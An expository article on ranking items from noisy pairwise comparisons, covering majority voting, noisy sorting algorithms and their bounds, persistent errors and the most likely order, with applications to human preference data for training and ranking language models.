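# Ranking from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons and the Aggregation of Unreliable Human Preferences

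## Comparisons, orders and errors

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two items is better or ranks higher. Ranking from noisy pairwise comparisons is the problem of ordering a set of items using only such judgements, some of which are wrong. An item can be anything that can be better or worse, such as a football team, a grant proposal or a paragraph of text.

*Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) describes two of the standard settings. In a soccer league, every match compares two teams, and the better team sometimes loses. In a panel of experts who rank items by importance, each opinion is a somewhat distorted view of the real order. A third setting arose with AI systems, whose developers ask paid or volunteer annotators to choose the better of two responses to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives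 an example from a dataset called PRISM. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a reminder to check the latest sources, and the annotator preferred the second answer.

Such choices matter because developers use them to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual sequence, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers start with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. The model produces responses, and annotators compare them in pairs. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, so that the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward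 model replaces the annotators in that last stage, so any errors or skew in their comparisons can carry over into the finished system.

### Why compare rather than score

A mark out of a hundred carries more information than a comparison, which yields a single bit. Anyone who has marks can also turn them into comparisons by checking which is larger, so it seems that asking for marks could never do worse than asking for comparisons.

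Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that argument on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They gave each of seven tasks to a hundred people, randomly assigning each person to score or to compare. People who compared circles by area were wrong 6 percent of the time. When the researchers converted other people's numerical estimates of the same areas into comparisons, 18 percent were wrong. For distances between cities, the figures were 17 and 46 percent. The gap was small for product taglines, at 29 and 31 percent. Taglines had no right answer, so the researchers counted disagreements between people instead of errors. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks.

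The likely reason is that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Scores also depend on how each person uses the scale, which varies widely. In a study of aesthetic judgement, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of ones and fives each gave ranged from 10 to 81 percent. Comparisons remove the difference between generous and harsh scorers. Annotators in that study agreed more closely with the group when comparing than when scoring, though the two ranges of agreement overlapped considerably. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparisons quicker and more consistent between raters.

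Shah and colleagues showed mathematically that comparisons give better final estimates only if their noise is low enough to make up for each one providing only a single bit of information. People who compared paragraphs by their number of spelling mistakes were wrong 40 percent of the time, not far from the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Noisy comparisons are worth collecting because many of them together can be much better than any one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 51 practising lawyers legal documents that a language model had written under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate. When the lawyers compared two documents, they picked the one from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time. When they marked documents against a detailed checklist, the higher-level document scored higher 54.2 percent of the time, and the marking took more than twice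 as long. The researchers then pooled the comparisons for each task to rank the three levels. The correlation between this ranking and the intended one averaged 0.908, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.150 for the checklist.

The better documents also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues ran a further set of comparisons in which they reversed which document was longer, and estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' margin over chance was associated with length. The lawyers may have been rewarding thoroughness or just bulk. We cannot distinguish these explanations by pooling the judgments, because pooling strengthens any tendency the lawyers share, whether or not it reflects quality.

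### Five items and ten results

In an example with five items, the true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D, E. The true order is the assumed ranking that a method is meant to recover from the comparisons. Someone compares each of the ten pairs once, with an error rate of 20 percent. The error rate, written *p*, is the probability that a comparison contradicts the true order. Unless stated otherwise, *p* is below one half, because at one half the answers would be coin tosses.

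We would then expect about two of the ten results to be wrong. In this example, the two wrong results are that C beats A and E beats D.

A tournament is a set of results with exactly one winner for every pair. The term comes from graph theory, where a single arrow joins each pair. A competition with brackets and finals, in which the loser of each match is eliminated, is called a knockout instead.

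One of the two mistakes is easier to detect than the other. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. These results form a cycle, meaning that no ranking can agree with all three, so anyone who believes in a true order knows that at least one of them is wrong, though not which. The mistake about D and E is undetectable because both items lose to A, B and C, and E's win over D is consistent with a ranking that ends in E, D.

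The natural ranking to infer is the most likely order, the one under which the observed comparisons are most probable. If errors are independent and *p* is the same for every pair, the ten results have probability *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*) under a ranking that contradicts *k* of them. At *p* = 0.2 each further contradiction divides this probability by four, so the most likely order is the one with the fewest contradictions. Here three rankings tie, with one contradiction each: A B C E D, B C A E D and C A B E D. The true order contradicts two results, so it is not among the most likely, and further analysis of the same ten results would not change that.

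### Two ways to measure how wrong a ranking is

Suppose a method breaks the tie at random and returns C A B E D. One way to measure the error is by each item's dislocation, the number of places it is from its true position.

| Item | True position | Returned position | Dislocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The total dislocation is 6 and the maximum dislocation is 2.

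The other way is to count the pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. This count is the Kemeny distance, which many authors call the Kendall tau distance. Here it is 3, because the returned ranking reverses A and C, B and C, and D and E. The person who made the comparisons ordered B and C correctly, but the method reversed them to fit an incorrect comparison.

The two measures are never far apart. For any ranking,

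½ × total dislocation ≤ Kemeny distance ≤ total dislocation.

In the example this becomes 3 ≤ 3 ≤ 6. The ranking C B A D E also has a Kemeny distance of 3, but its total dislocation is only 4, so the inequality becomes 2 ≤ 3 ≤ 4. The left-hand side is easy to prove. As Mao (2018) notes in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, the Kemeny distance equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Each swap moves two items by one place, so it can add at most 2 to the total dislocation. The right-hand side is harder to prove. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved a sharper version in 1977, which Hadjicostas and Monico (2015) restate in *A new inequality related to the Diaconis-Graham inequalities*. In this version, the Kemeny distance plus the smallest number of exchanges needed to sort the list, between neighbours or not, is at most the total dislocation.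 Sorting C A B E D takes three exchanges, so the sum is 3 + 3 = 6, which equals the total dislocation.

A guarantee about total dislocation carries over to Kemeny distance, and vice versa, up to a factor of two, but maximum dislocation needs its own guarantee. Suppose a league of a hundred teams has two faulty tables. In the first, every team has changed places with a neighbour. In the second, one team has dropped from first to fifty-first, and the fifty teams it passed have each moved up one. Both tables have a total dislocation of 100 and a Kemeny distance of 50, but the maximum dislocation is 1 in the first and 50 in the second.

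### Four questions

How much anyone can recover from noisy comparisons depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Can one ask about the same pair again and get a fresh answer?
2. Are the errors independent of one another?
3. Does the error rate depend on the pair?
4. Does a true order exist at all?

A repeatable error occurs independently at random each time someone compares a pair, so repeating the comparison and taking the majority answer removes it. The psychologist Louis Thurstone based his theory in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) on the observation that one person judges the same two things, such as handwriting specimens, differently on different occasions. A persistent error is fixed for each pair, so repeating the comparison gives the same answer. A finished league season is similar, because nobody can replay the matches. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) write in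 *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* that when errors are persistent, no method can guarantee even a modest fixed probability of recovering the true order exactly as the number of items grows. Braverman and Mossel proved that the most likely order nevertheless stays close to the true one.

Thurstone thought that asking several people to compare lifted weights was as good as asking one person several times. He was less certain about handwriting or English composition, but for practical purposes he allowed the substitution, provided that the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about the specimens. Many of the problems with human preference data arise when the group is split in this way.

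The case for majority voting depends on voters judging independently. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, considers a hundred voters who are each right 60 percent of the time and who split 55 to 45. If they judged independently, this split is about 58 times more probable when the majority is right than when it is wrong. But suppose the 55 all took their opinion from one newspaper and the 45 from another, and each paper is right 60 percent of the time. Then there are only two opinions, one on each side, and the count favours neither. Independence between pairs matters too, because a judge who overrates one item will tend to get several of its comparisons wrong together.

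*Uneven error rates.* In the simplest model every comparison has the same *p*, so in the example E is as likely to beat A as to beat D. This is implausible for soccer teams. Mao contrasts this model with ones in which each item has a score and the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores. The best known of these is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the logistic function. Geissmann and colleagues take an intermediate approach, letting each pair have its own error rate up to some ceiling. Error rates can also differ between judges. If some members of a committee are right 90 percent of the time and others 60 percent, Young shows that the best rule gives each stronger member about 5.4 times the vote of a weaker one. The weaker members still get a vote because their independent opinions carry some information.

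Everything so far assumes that a true order exists, and "error" has no meaning without one. Young retells an example from the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and political philosopher, in which sixty voters prefer *a* to *b* by 33 to 27, *b* to *c* by 42 to 18, and *c* to *a* by 35 to 25. Suppose *a* is more police, *b* is longer sentences and *c* is training for former convicts. If the voters are all judging which policy cuts crime most per dollar, a right answer exists and some of them have missed it. The most likely order then comes from dropping the narrowest of the three majorities, which gives *b*, *c*, *a*. If the voters want different things from a justice system, it's possible that nobody has made a mistake and that the cycle describes the group accurately. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, add that cycles can arise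 when one person judges by several criteria at once, so they study a model in which the truth behind the votes may be a tournament with cycles.

### From Condorcet to computer science

In his 1785 theory of voting, Condorcet treated votes as fallible judgements about which choice is best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits him with a novel and statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking. In 1927 Thurstone introduced comparison to psychology as a way of measuring things that have no physical unit. A year later Ernst Zermelo, who was interested in chess, described what is now called the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount that the subject then received little attention for most of a quarter of a century, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered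 the model in 1952. Analysts have since applied it to wine tasting, journal citations and the training of language models. In 1957 Colin Mallows proposed a model for whole rankings, in which the probability of a ranking falls exponentially with its Kemeny distance from the true order. One can generate such a ranking by comparing every pair with a constant error rate and starting over whenever the results contain a cycle. Computer scientists began to study the problem seriously around 1990, when Uriel Feige and colleagues worked out how many comparisons it takes to sort a list if repeating a comparison gives an independent error. Nearly two decades later, Braverman and Mossel studied persistent errors, where repeating a comparison gives the same answer.

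## Errors that repetition removes

Suppose that comparisons can be repeated with independent errors, and that every comparison has the same error rate *p*. Majority voting then works, but the best methods sort a whole list with far fewer comparisons than repeating each one for a majority vote would take.

### How quickly a majority becomes reliable

The majority of *m* answers is wrong when more than half of them are wrong. A particular sequence of answers with *k* wrong ones has probability *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*m* − *k*). Wrong answers are less probable than right ones, so if *k* is more than half of *m*, this is less than (*p*(1 − *p*))^(*m*/2). When *m* is odd, exactly half of the 2^*m* possible sequences have a wrong majority. Adding up their probabilities gives

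chance of a wrong majority < ½ × (4*p*(1 − *p*))^(*m*/2).

The quantity 4*p*(1 − *p*) is below 1 unless *p* is one half, so the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of votes. At *p* = 0.3 it is 0.84, and every eight additional votes halve the bound. The actual chance is smaller than the bound. A single vote is wrong 30 percent of the time, the majority of 11 votes about 7.8 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 votes about once in 77,000 times.

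### Repeating every comparison in a sort

When every comparison is correct, a good sorting method such as merge sort needs about *n* log₂ *n* comparisons for *n* items. The logarithm is the number of times one can halve the list before a single item remains. For 1,000 items the logarithm is about 10, so sorting takes about 10,000 comparisons.

Such a method goes wrong when it gets only one noisy answer per comparison, because it never corrects early mistakes. Quicksort, for example, picks a random item as a pivot, compares all the others with it, and sorts the items above and below the pivot separately. An item placed on the wrong side stays there. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) shows that misplacing an item that belongs *k* places from the pivot reverses *k* pairs. When *p* is small, the expected total is about *pn*² reversed pairs. With 1,000 items and an error rate of 1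 percent, that is about 10,000 pairs, or 2 percent of all pairs.

A sort gives the exact order only if every comparison comes out right. If each of its *N* comparisons has at most a δ/*N* chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ. The error rate of a majority vote falls exponentially with the number of votes, so a number of votes proportional to log(*N*/δ) is enough for each comparison. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026), which uses the same argument for a different problem, includes the dependence on the error rate *p*, with the number of votes growing as log(*N*/δ)/(½ − *p*)². For a fixed δ, log *N* grows in step with log *n*, so the total number of votes is of order *n*(log *n*)².

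If a sort of 1,000 items uses 10,000 comparisons and is allowed at most a 5 percent chance of failure, each comparison can have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of being wrong. When individual votes are wrong 25 percent of the time, this takes 69 votes per comparison, or 690,000 in all.

Many of those votes are unnecessary, because one side is often far ahead well before the sixty-ninth. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyses a test that stops early. The test starts at even odds, and each answer multiplies the odds that the winning item is the better one by (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 3 in this example. It ends when one item has won 12 more times than the other, which puts the odds above 500,000 to 1. The better item's lead grows by 1 − 2*p* = ½ per comparison on average, so the test takes about 24 comparisons instead of 69, and the whole sort takes about 240,000.

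Stopping early reduces the number of votes, but the extra factor of log *n* remains. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues show in *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) why merge sort with majority votes cannot avoid this factor. If the number of votes per comparison stays fixed while the list grows, at least one comparison keeps a constant chance of being wrong, so the sort fails at least that often.

### A search that can turn back

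*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) describes a way to sort with order *n* log *n* comparisons. The method builds a sorted list by inserting one item at a time. Ordinary binary search finds a new item's place by comparing it with the middle of the list, discarding half, and repeating the process on the rest. A single error permanently puts the item in the wrong half. The search in this method can backtrack after an error.

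1. Picture the search as a tree in which each node stands for an interval of the sorted list. The root is the whole range, its two children are the lower and upper halves, and the leaves are the gaps between neighbouring items.
2. At each node, first compare the new item with both ends of the interval. If either answer puts the item outside, go back up to the parent node.
3. If both answers put it inside, compare it with the item in the middle of the interval and go down to the half that the answer indicates.
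4. Below each leaf hangs a chain of extra nodes that all stand for the same gap. Each passed check moves the search one node down the chain, and each failed check moves it one node back up.
5. Stop after a fixed number of steps, proportional to log(*n*/*Q*), where *Q* is the allowed chance of failure. Insert the item in the gap that the search has reached.

Suppose the list is 2, 5, 7 and the new item is 6. The first comparison wrongly puts 6 below 5, so the search moves to the interval below 5. The check there compares 6 with 5 again, this time correctly, and the search returns to the whole range. Another comparison with 5 sends the search to the interval above 5, and a comparison with 7 then sends it to the gap between 5 and 7. Further correct checks move it down that gap's chain.

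From any node, exactly one move leads towards the bottom of the correct chain. Feige and colleagues repeat each comparison just often enough to make the probability of that move at least two thirds. At an error rate of 25 percent, five votes are sufficient. Unlike in the simple method, the number of votes depends on *p* and not on the length of the list. A wrong move takes one step and undoing it takes another, so on average the search gains at least one level every three steps. The tree is about log₂ *n* levels deep. In a long run of steps, the chance of falling far behind that average is exponentially small, so a number of steps proportional to log(*n*/*Q*) is enough. Allowing each of the *n* insertions a failure chance of *Q*/*n* keeps the total failure chance below *Q*, and the total number of comparisons is of order *n* log(*n*/*Q*).

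Sorting takes about *n* log₂ *n* comparisons even when every answer is correct. Errors that repetition removes therefore multiply the number of comparisons needed by a factor that depends on *p* but not on the length of the list.

Finding only the best item takes fewer comparisons than ranking all the items. Feige and colleagues describe a knockout tournament in which teams play one game per match in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. They liken it to the National Basketball Association championship. Each round adds only two games per match while the number of teams halves, so the total number of games is proportional to the number of teams. With 16 teams, the tournament takes 37 games, compared with 15 in an ordinary knockout. If the better team loses any single game 25 percent of the time, the best team wins the ordinary knockout 32 percent of the time and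 the lengthened one 53 percent of the time. Multiplying the number of games in every round by a large enough constant makes the result as reliable as required.

### The exact cost

Two methods that both need on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons can still differ greatly in how many they use. To measure this difference, Wang and colleagues borrowed the idea of channel capacity from communications engineering, which is the highest rate at which messages can get through a noisy channel reliably. They defined the noisy sorting capacity as the highest ratio of *n* log₂ *n* to the expected number of comparisons at which the chance of failure still goes to zero as the list grows. At an error rate of 25 percent, they bounded it between 0.094 and 0.189.

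Gu and Xu closed the gap. They proved that sorting *n* items with a vanishing chance of failure takes

( 1/*I*(*p*) + 1/((1 − 2*p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*)) ) × *n* log₂ *n*

comparisons, up to a factor that tends to 1 as *n* grows. This many are enough, and no method can manage with fewer. At an error rate of 25 percent, the capacity is 0.152.

The first term is the number of comparisons needed to find roughly where each item belongs. Picking out one order from all the possible orders of *n* items takes about *n* log₂ *n* bits. One comparison provides *I*(*p*) = 1 − *h*(*p*) bits, where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the information lost to noise. An error-free comparison provides one bit, but at *p* = 0.25 a comparison provides only 0.19 bits, so it takes 5.3 of them to get the same information.

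The second term is the number of comparisons needed to confirm the order of neighbouring items. Even checking that a finished list is in order requires comparing each item with the next. There are about *n* such pairs, so each check can fail with probability at most about 1/*n*. The early-stopping test described above achieves this with about log₂ *n* / ((1 − 2*p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*)) comparisons per pair.

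The total number of comparisons needed is about the sum of the two terms, not just the larger one, because the terms count different comparisons. To show this, Gu and Xu considered an easier problem, in which the true order is divided into hidden groups of log₂ *n* consecutive items. Comparing two members of the same group reveals, without error, that they belong together, and the items inside a group don't need to be ordered. This easier problem still takes about *n* log₂ *n* / *I*(*p*) comparisons between items from different groups. Ordering the items inside the groups correctly takes further comparisons, all between members of the same group.

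| Error rate | First term | Second term | Sum | Comparisons for 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.10 | 1.88 | 0.39 | 2.28 | 23,000 |
| 0.25 | 5.30 | 1.26 | 6.56 | 65,000 |
| 0.40 | 34.42 | 8.55 | 42.97 | 428,000 |

These figures are benchmarks, too rough for planning the number of comparisons, because the formula leaves out smaller terms. One of these is of order *n* log log *n*, and for 1,000 items log₂ log₂ *n* is still a third of log₂ *n*.

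Gu and Xu's own method resembles quicksort with many pivots. It first sorts a random sample of about *n*/log₂ *n* items, then uses noisy binary search to place every other item between two members of the sample. The search comes from *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) and gives every possible position a weight instead of walking through a tree. It picks comparisons that divide the total weight nearly in half. After each answer, it multiplies the weights of the positions that agree with the answer by 1 − *p* and the rest by *p*. Gu and Xu let this search misplace about one item in log₂ *n*, which reduces the number of comparisons it needs. They then sort the short lists between pivots much more reliably and reinsert the few misplaced items.

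Inserting items one at a time, as Feige and colleagues did, necessarily takes more comparisons. Each insertion has to be almost certainly right when it happens, which means ruling out the places on both sides, and this doubles the second term. For 1,000 items at an error rate of 25 percent, the number of comparisons rises from about 65,000 to about 78,000.

Since the upper and lower bounds agree, later work could improve only the smaller terms, and Geissmann and colleagues still cited Gu and Xu's result as the current one in 2025. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) studies a different problem, in which someone proposes a complete ranking in each round and is given a pair that it puts in the wrong order. Up to *k* of these corrections may be false. The number of rounds is of order *n* log *n* + *nk*, so each false correction adds about as many rounds as there are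 items.

### What this means for collecting judgements

At one minute per judgement, 65,000 comparisons take about 1,100 hours, and the simple method's 690,000 take 11,500. The table also shows that when *p* is near one half, halving the margin over guessing roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. If one group of annotators is wrong 40 percent of the time and another 25 percent, it is worth paying the second group up to six times as much per judgement.

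Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to ranking AI models in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*. A sorting method such as quicksort chooses which two models to compare. The procedure then collects human judgements one at a time, each on a prompt chosen as likely to separate the two models, and stops when the evidence for either model is strong enough. It allows a higher chance of error on pairs that are nearly tied or hard to settle. The researchers tested it on existing collections of judgements, including one with 46 models from LMArena, a website where users vote between anonymous responses.

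On the LMArena data, the quicksort version used 9.7 percent of the available judgements. Its ranking agreed with 61.0 percent of the pairwise data, compared with 62.6 percent for a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the judgements and 50 percent for a random order. The quicksort version therefore achieved about 87 percent of the Bradley–Terry model's improvement over a random order. On the other two collections, it used 22 and 7 percent of the judgements and achieved 95 and 99 percent of the improvement.

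Comparisons are easy to repeat in that setting because the items are models. Each new prompt gives a new comparison of the same two models, and the better model is defined as the one that wins more than half of such comparisons. When the items are two particular responses, the comparison can only be repeated by showing someone the same two texts again, and the new answer may not be independent of the old one.

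Backtracking search can tolerate some dependence between errors. Xu (2026), in *Local Search with Correlated Randomness*, allows errors to come in predictable runs, as long as the whole sequence is unpredictable enough. The guaranteed number of comparisons grows in proportion to the depth of the search tree when the errors are well within that limit, and with the cube of the depth when they are at it.

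Further votes repeat mistakes that the judges share rather than removing them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the majority of nine AI judges was right 72 percent of the time on one language task, where independent votes would have reached about 94 percent. Asking one person again can also repeat an error if it comes from a misreading or a settled view.

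## Errors that repetition cannot remove

If errors are persistent, the only way to correct a wrong result is to use the results from other pairs. In *Noisy sorting without resampling* (2008), Braverman and Mossel worked out how much those other results can correct, and they extended the analysis in their 2009 paper.

### One answer for every pair

In this model, *n* items have a true order, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs has exactly one answer. Each answer is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. With 1,000 items and an error rate of 25 percent, about 125,000 of the 499,500 answers are wrong.

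As in the five-item example, the most likely order is the one that contradicts the fewest answers, because each additional contradiction divides the probability of the results by (1 − *p*)/*p*. The 2009 paper also covers answers of unequal reliability, weighting each contradiction in proportion to log((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is specific to that answer, as in Young's best rule for committees.

Independence is most plausible when a different expert judges each pair, as in the panel Braverman and Mossel describe. They note that the proofs can be adapted to a weaker condition, in which every answer is right with at least some fixed probability above one half, whatever the other answers are. A single judge who overrates one item can easily violate even this condition. If the judge has wrongly preferred that item to several better ones, the next comparison between it and a better item may well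 be more likely wrong than right.

### Why the exact order is out of reach

The only evidence about the order of the items that truly rank 500th and 501st is their comparison with each other. Every other item is either better than both or worse than both, so its results against them have the same probabilities whichever of the two is better. Their own comparison, which Braverman and Mossel call "one noisy bit", is wrong 25 percent of the time.

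The 1,000 items contain 500 separate pairs of this kind (first and second, third and fourth, and so on). Even if we knew which two items belonged to each pair and had only to decide which was better, we could do no better than follow the direct comparison each time. Any method will therefore reverse at least 125 of the 500 pairs on average, and its chance of getting all 500 right is less than 1 in 10^62. Each reversed pair adds at least 2 to the total dislocation, so the total is at least 250 on average. Comparing the items with another thousand items would help only where a new item falls between two neighbours.

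Geissmann and colleagues extend the argument to two items that are *k* places apart. Imagine exchanging the two items together with all their results. A method that sees only the results cannot tell the two situations apart, so if it orders the pair correctly in one, it gets the other wrong. The exchange changes whether 2*k* − 1 comparisons are correct, namely the one between the two items and two for each item that lies between them. Each of these makes the exchanged situation less probable by a factor of *p*/(1 − *p*) at worst. Any method therefore reverses the pair with probability at least

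½ × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*k* − 1).

This falls exponentially as *k* grows, but a long list contains many pairs. The researchers conclude that no method can reliably keep the maximum dislocation below order log *n* or the average total dislocation below order *n*.

### How close the most likely order comes

Braverman and Mossel proved that the most likely order achieves both of these limits, up to constant factors. For any fixed error rate below one half, with a probability that approaches 1 as the list grows, every most likely order satisfies

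total dislocation ≤ *c*₁ × *n* and maximum dislocation ≤ *c*₂ × log *n*,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ depend on the error rate but not on *n*. The average item is thus a bounded number of places from its true position, however long the list. Longer lists do not get worse on average because each item also takes part in more comparisons.

The proof first asks how often a particular wrong order can beat the true one. Suppose the two orders disagree about *d* pairs, so that their Kemeny distance is *d*. They contradict the same answers on all other pairs. The wrong order can do at least as well as the true one only if at least half of the answers on those *d* pairs are wrong. This is the same calculation as for a majority vote, with *d* different pairs instead of *d* repetitions of one pair. Braverman and Mossel bound the chance by

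exp(−2*d*(½ − *p*)²),

which is about 0.88^*d* at an error rate of 25 percent. For an order that reverses 100 pairs, it is below 4 in a million.

Orders that differ very little from the true one often beat it, meaning that they contradict fewer answers. With 1,000 items, 999 orders swap just one pair of neighbours, and each beats the true order with probability 25 percent, so about 250 of them do. A typical order reverses about 250,000 pairs, and its chance of beating the true order is below 10^−13,000. There are only about 10^2568 orders in all, so there is essentially no chance that any typical order beats the true one.

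The proof finds the boundary by counting the orders at each distance from the true order. An order is determined by how many places each item has moved and in which direction. There are at most 2^*n* choices of direction. If the total dislocation is at most *cn*, the number of ways to divide it among the items is at most (*e*(1 + *c*))^*n*. So there are at most (2*e*(1 + *c*))^*n* such orders. By the inequality between dislocation and Kemeny distance, an order with total dislocation *cn* reverses at least *cn*/2 pairs, so it beats the true order with probability at most exp(−*cn*(½ − *p*)²).

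By a union bound, the chance that any of these orders beats the true one is at most the number of orders multiplied by the chance for each. Per item, the number of orders grows only linearly with *c*, while the chance falls exponentially. At an error rate of 25 percent, the number per item is 5.4(1 + *c*) and the chance falls by a factor of *e*^(*c*/16), which is larger once *c* exceeds about 100. In a long enough list, the average dislocation is therefore very unlikely to exceed about 100 places.

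That figure is the upper bound the proof guarantees, and the true average may be much smaller. Shuffling 1,000 items at random gives an average dislocation of 333, so the guarantee means little for a list of that length. It is strong for a list of a million items, where a random shuffle gives 333,000.

### From the average to the worst item

A bound on the average still allows a few items to be very far from their true positions. Suppose the most likely order puts the item that truly ranks 300th in 400th place. Because this order is the most likely, moving the item back to 300th cannot reduce the number of contradictions. At least half of the 100 items it would pass must therefore have beaten it.

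If those 100 items are the ones that truly rank 301st to 400th, all of them are worse than the misplaced item, and at least 50 of its 100 comparisons with them are wrong. The chance of this is again below 4 in a million, and it falls exponentially with the distance moved. There are about *n*² combinations of an item and a wrong place for it, and a distance of order log *n* is enough to make it unlikely that any of them occurs.

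The remaining possibility is that many of the items in between do not belong there either. In a stretch of *m* places, order *m* items would then each have moved at least order *m* places, giving a total dislocation of at least order *m*². But any stretch of a most likely order is itself a most likely order of the items in it, since otherwise rearranging the stretch would make the whole order more likely. The bound on the average therefore applies to the stretch too, and limits its total dislocation to order *m*. These two statements contradict each other once *m* exceeds a large enough multiple of log *n*, so no item can have moved that far. The full proof also deals with items that cross the ends of the stretch and with long moves that overlap.

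### Finding the most likely order

Because the most likely order is close to the true one, an algorithm can also find it without trying every order. Braverman and Mossel's algorithm adds the items one at a time at random and keeps a most likely order of those added so far.

1. Divide the current list into blocks whose length is a multiple of log *n*.
2. Compare the new item with all the items in each block. The majorities show roughly which block it belongs in.
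3. Insert the item there. Every item is now within *k* places of its position in the new most likely order, where *k* is also a multiple of log *n*.
4. Repair the list by dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem, stores the answers and combines them.

For example, when *k* = 10, the items now in places 111 to 190 certainly belong somewhere in the segment from 101 to 200, and items outside places 91 to 210 certainly don't. That leaves 40 items near the two ends in doubt, and exactly 20 of them belong in the segment. For every possible choice of those 20, the algorithm stores the best order, which it builds from stored orders for the segment's two halves. It then repeats this for segments twice as long until it has ordered the whole list.

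There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 items from 40, so even *k* = 10 requires a lot of computation. In general, the repair takes time of order *n* × *k*² × 2^(6*k*). Because *k* is a constant multiple of log *n*, 2^(6*k*) is a fixed power of *n*, and the running time is polynomial in *n*.

Geissmann and colleagues give a running time of *n*^(3 + *f*(*p*)), where *f*(*p*) is roughly 110,525/(1 − 2*p*)^4. At an error rate of 25 percent, the exponent is about 1.8 million. Their earlier papers have ½ − *p* in the denominator instead of 1 − 2*p*, which makes *f*(*p*) sixteen times larger. With either formula, the algorithm shows only that the problem is tractable in principle.

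Braverman and Mossel's own statements of the exponent also differ. In the abstract of the 2009 paper, the exponent grows as (½ − *p*)^−(3 + ε), for any small ε, as *p* approaches one half. In Theorem 8 of the same paper, and in the 2008 paper, it grows as (½ − *p*)^−4. The smaller exponent depends on a claim that the chance of a wrong majority among *m* answers falls at a rate proportional to (½ − *p*)*m*. That claim looks too strong, because near one half the rate for independent errors is proportional to (½ − *p*)²*m*. The (½ − *p*)^−4 result is safer to cite because the 2008 paper derives it without this claim.

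The number of comparisons is much more modest. Order *n* log *n* comparisons are enough if the algorithm can choose which pairs to compare. It uses the backtracking search of Feige and colleagues, but instead of repeating a comparison, it compares the new item with other items nearby. This works because neighbours in an almost sorted list are nearly interchangeable for this purpose, and the errors in comparisons with them are independent.

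### Why counting wins does worse

The obvious alternative is to sort the items by their number of wins, as a league table does. With an error rate of *p*, moving one place down the true order lowers an item's expected number of wins by 1 − 2*p*, which is half a win when *p* is 25 percent. In a list of *n* items, the actual number of wins has a standard deviation of √((*n* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*)), or about 14 wins for 1,000 items at the same error rate. This equals the expected difference between items about 27 places apart, so an item typically ends up about that far too high or too low.

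This error grows with the square root of *n*. For a million items, it is about 870 places, while the maximum dislocation of the most likely order grows only with log *n*. Braverman and Mossel add that the probability that the best item has the most wins falls roughly as 1/√*n*. (In an ordinary knockout of 1,024 items, it would have to win ten matches in a row, with a chance of 5.6 percent.)

Win counts are inaccurate because most of the comparisons they include add little information once an item's approximate rank is known. If an item almost certainly ranks between 450th and 550th, its results against the bottom 400 items are of very little use in placing it within that range, but errors in those results still add noise to the count. Several of the faster methods that followed start from this observation.

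### Arbitrary results and random errors

Finding the order that contradicts the fewest results is a well-known problem, even without the assumption that a true order exists. Computer scientists call it the minimum feedback arc set problem on tournaments. An arc is an arrow from winner to loser, and a feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2006) introduce the problem in *How to rank with few errors* with a chess tournament in which everyone has played everyone else and the organiser wants a ranking with as few upsets as possible.

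Finding the ranking with the fewest upsets is NP-hard for arbitrary results. Braverman and Mossel cite Ailon, Charikar and Newman (2005) and Noga Alon (2006) for this result. No known method solves every case in polynomial time, and one that did would also solve many other problems that researchers believe to be intractable. Some special classes are easy. If no two cycles in a set share an arrow, any ranking must contradict at least one arrow in each cycle, so the number of cycles is a lower bound on the number of upsets. Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, give fast exact methods for the class of tournaments in which this lower bound is always achievable, whatever weights the arrows have.

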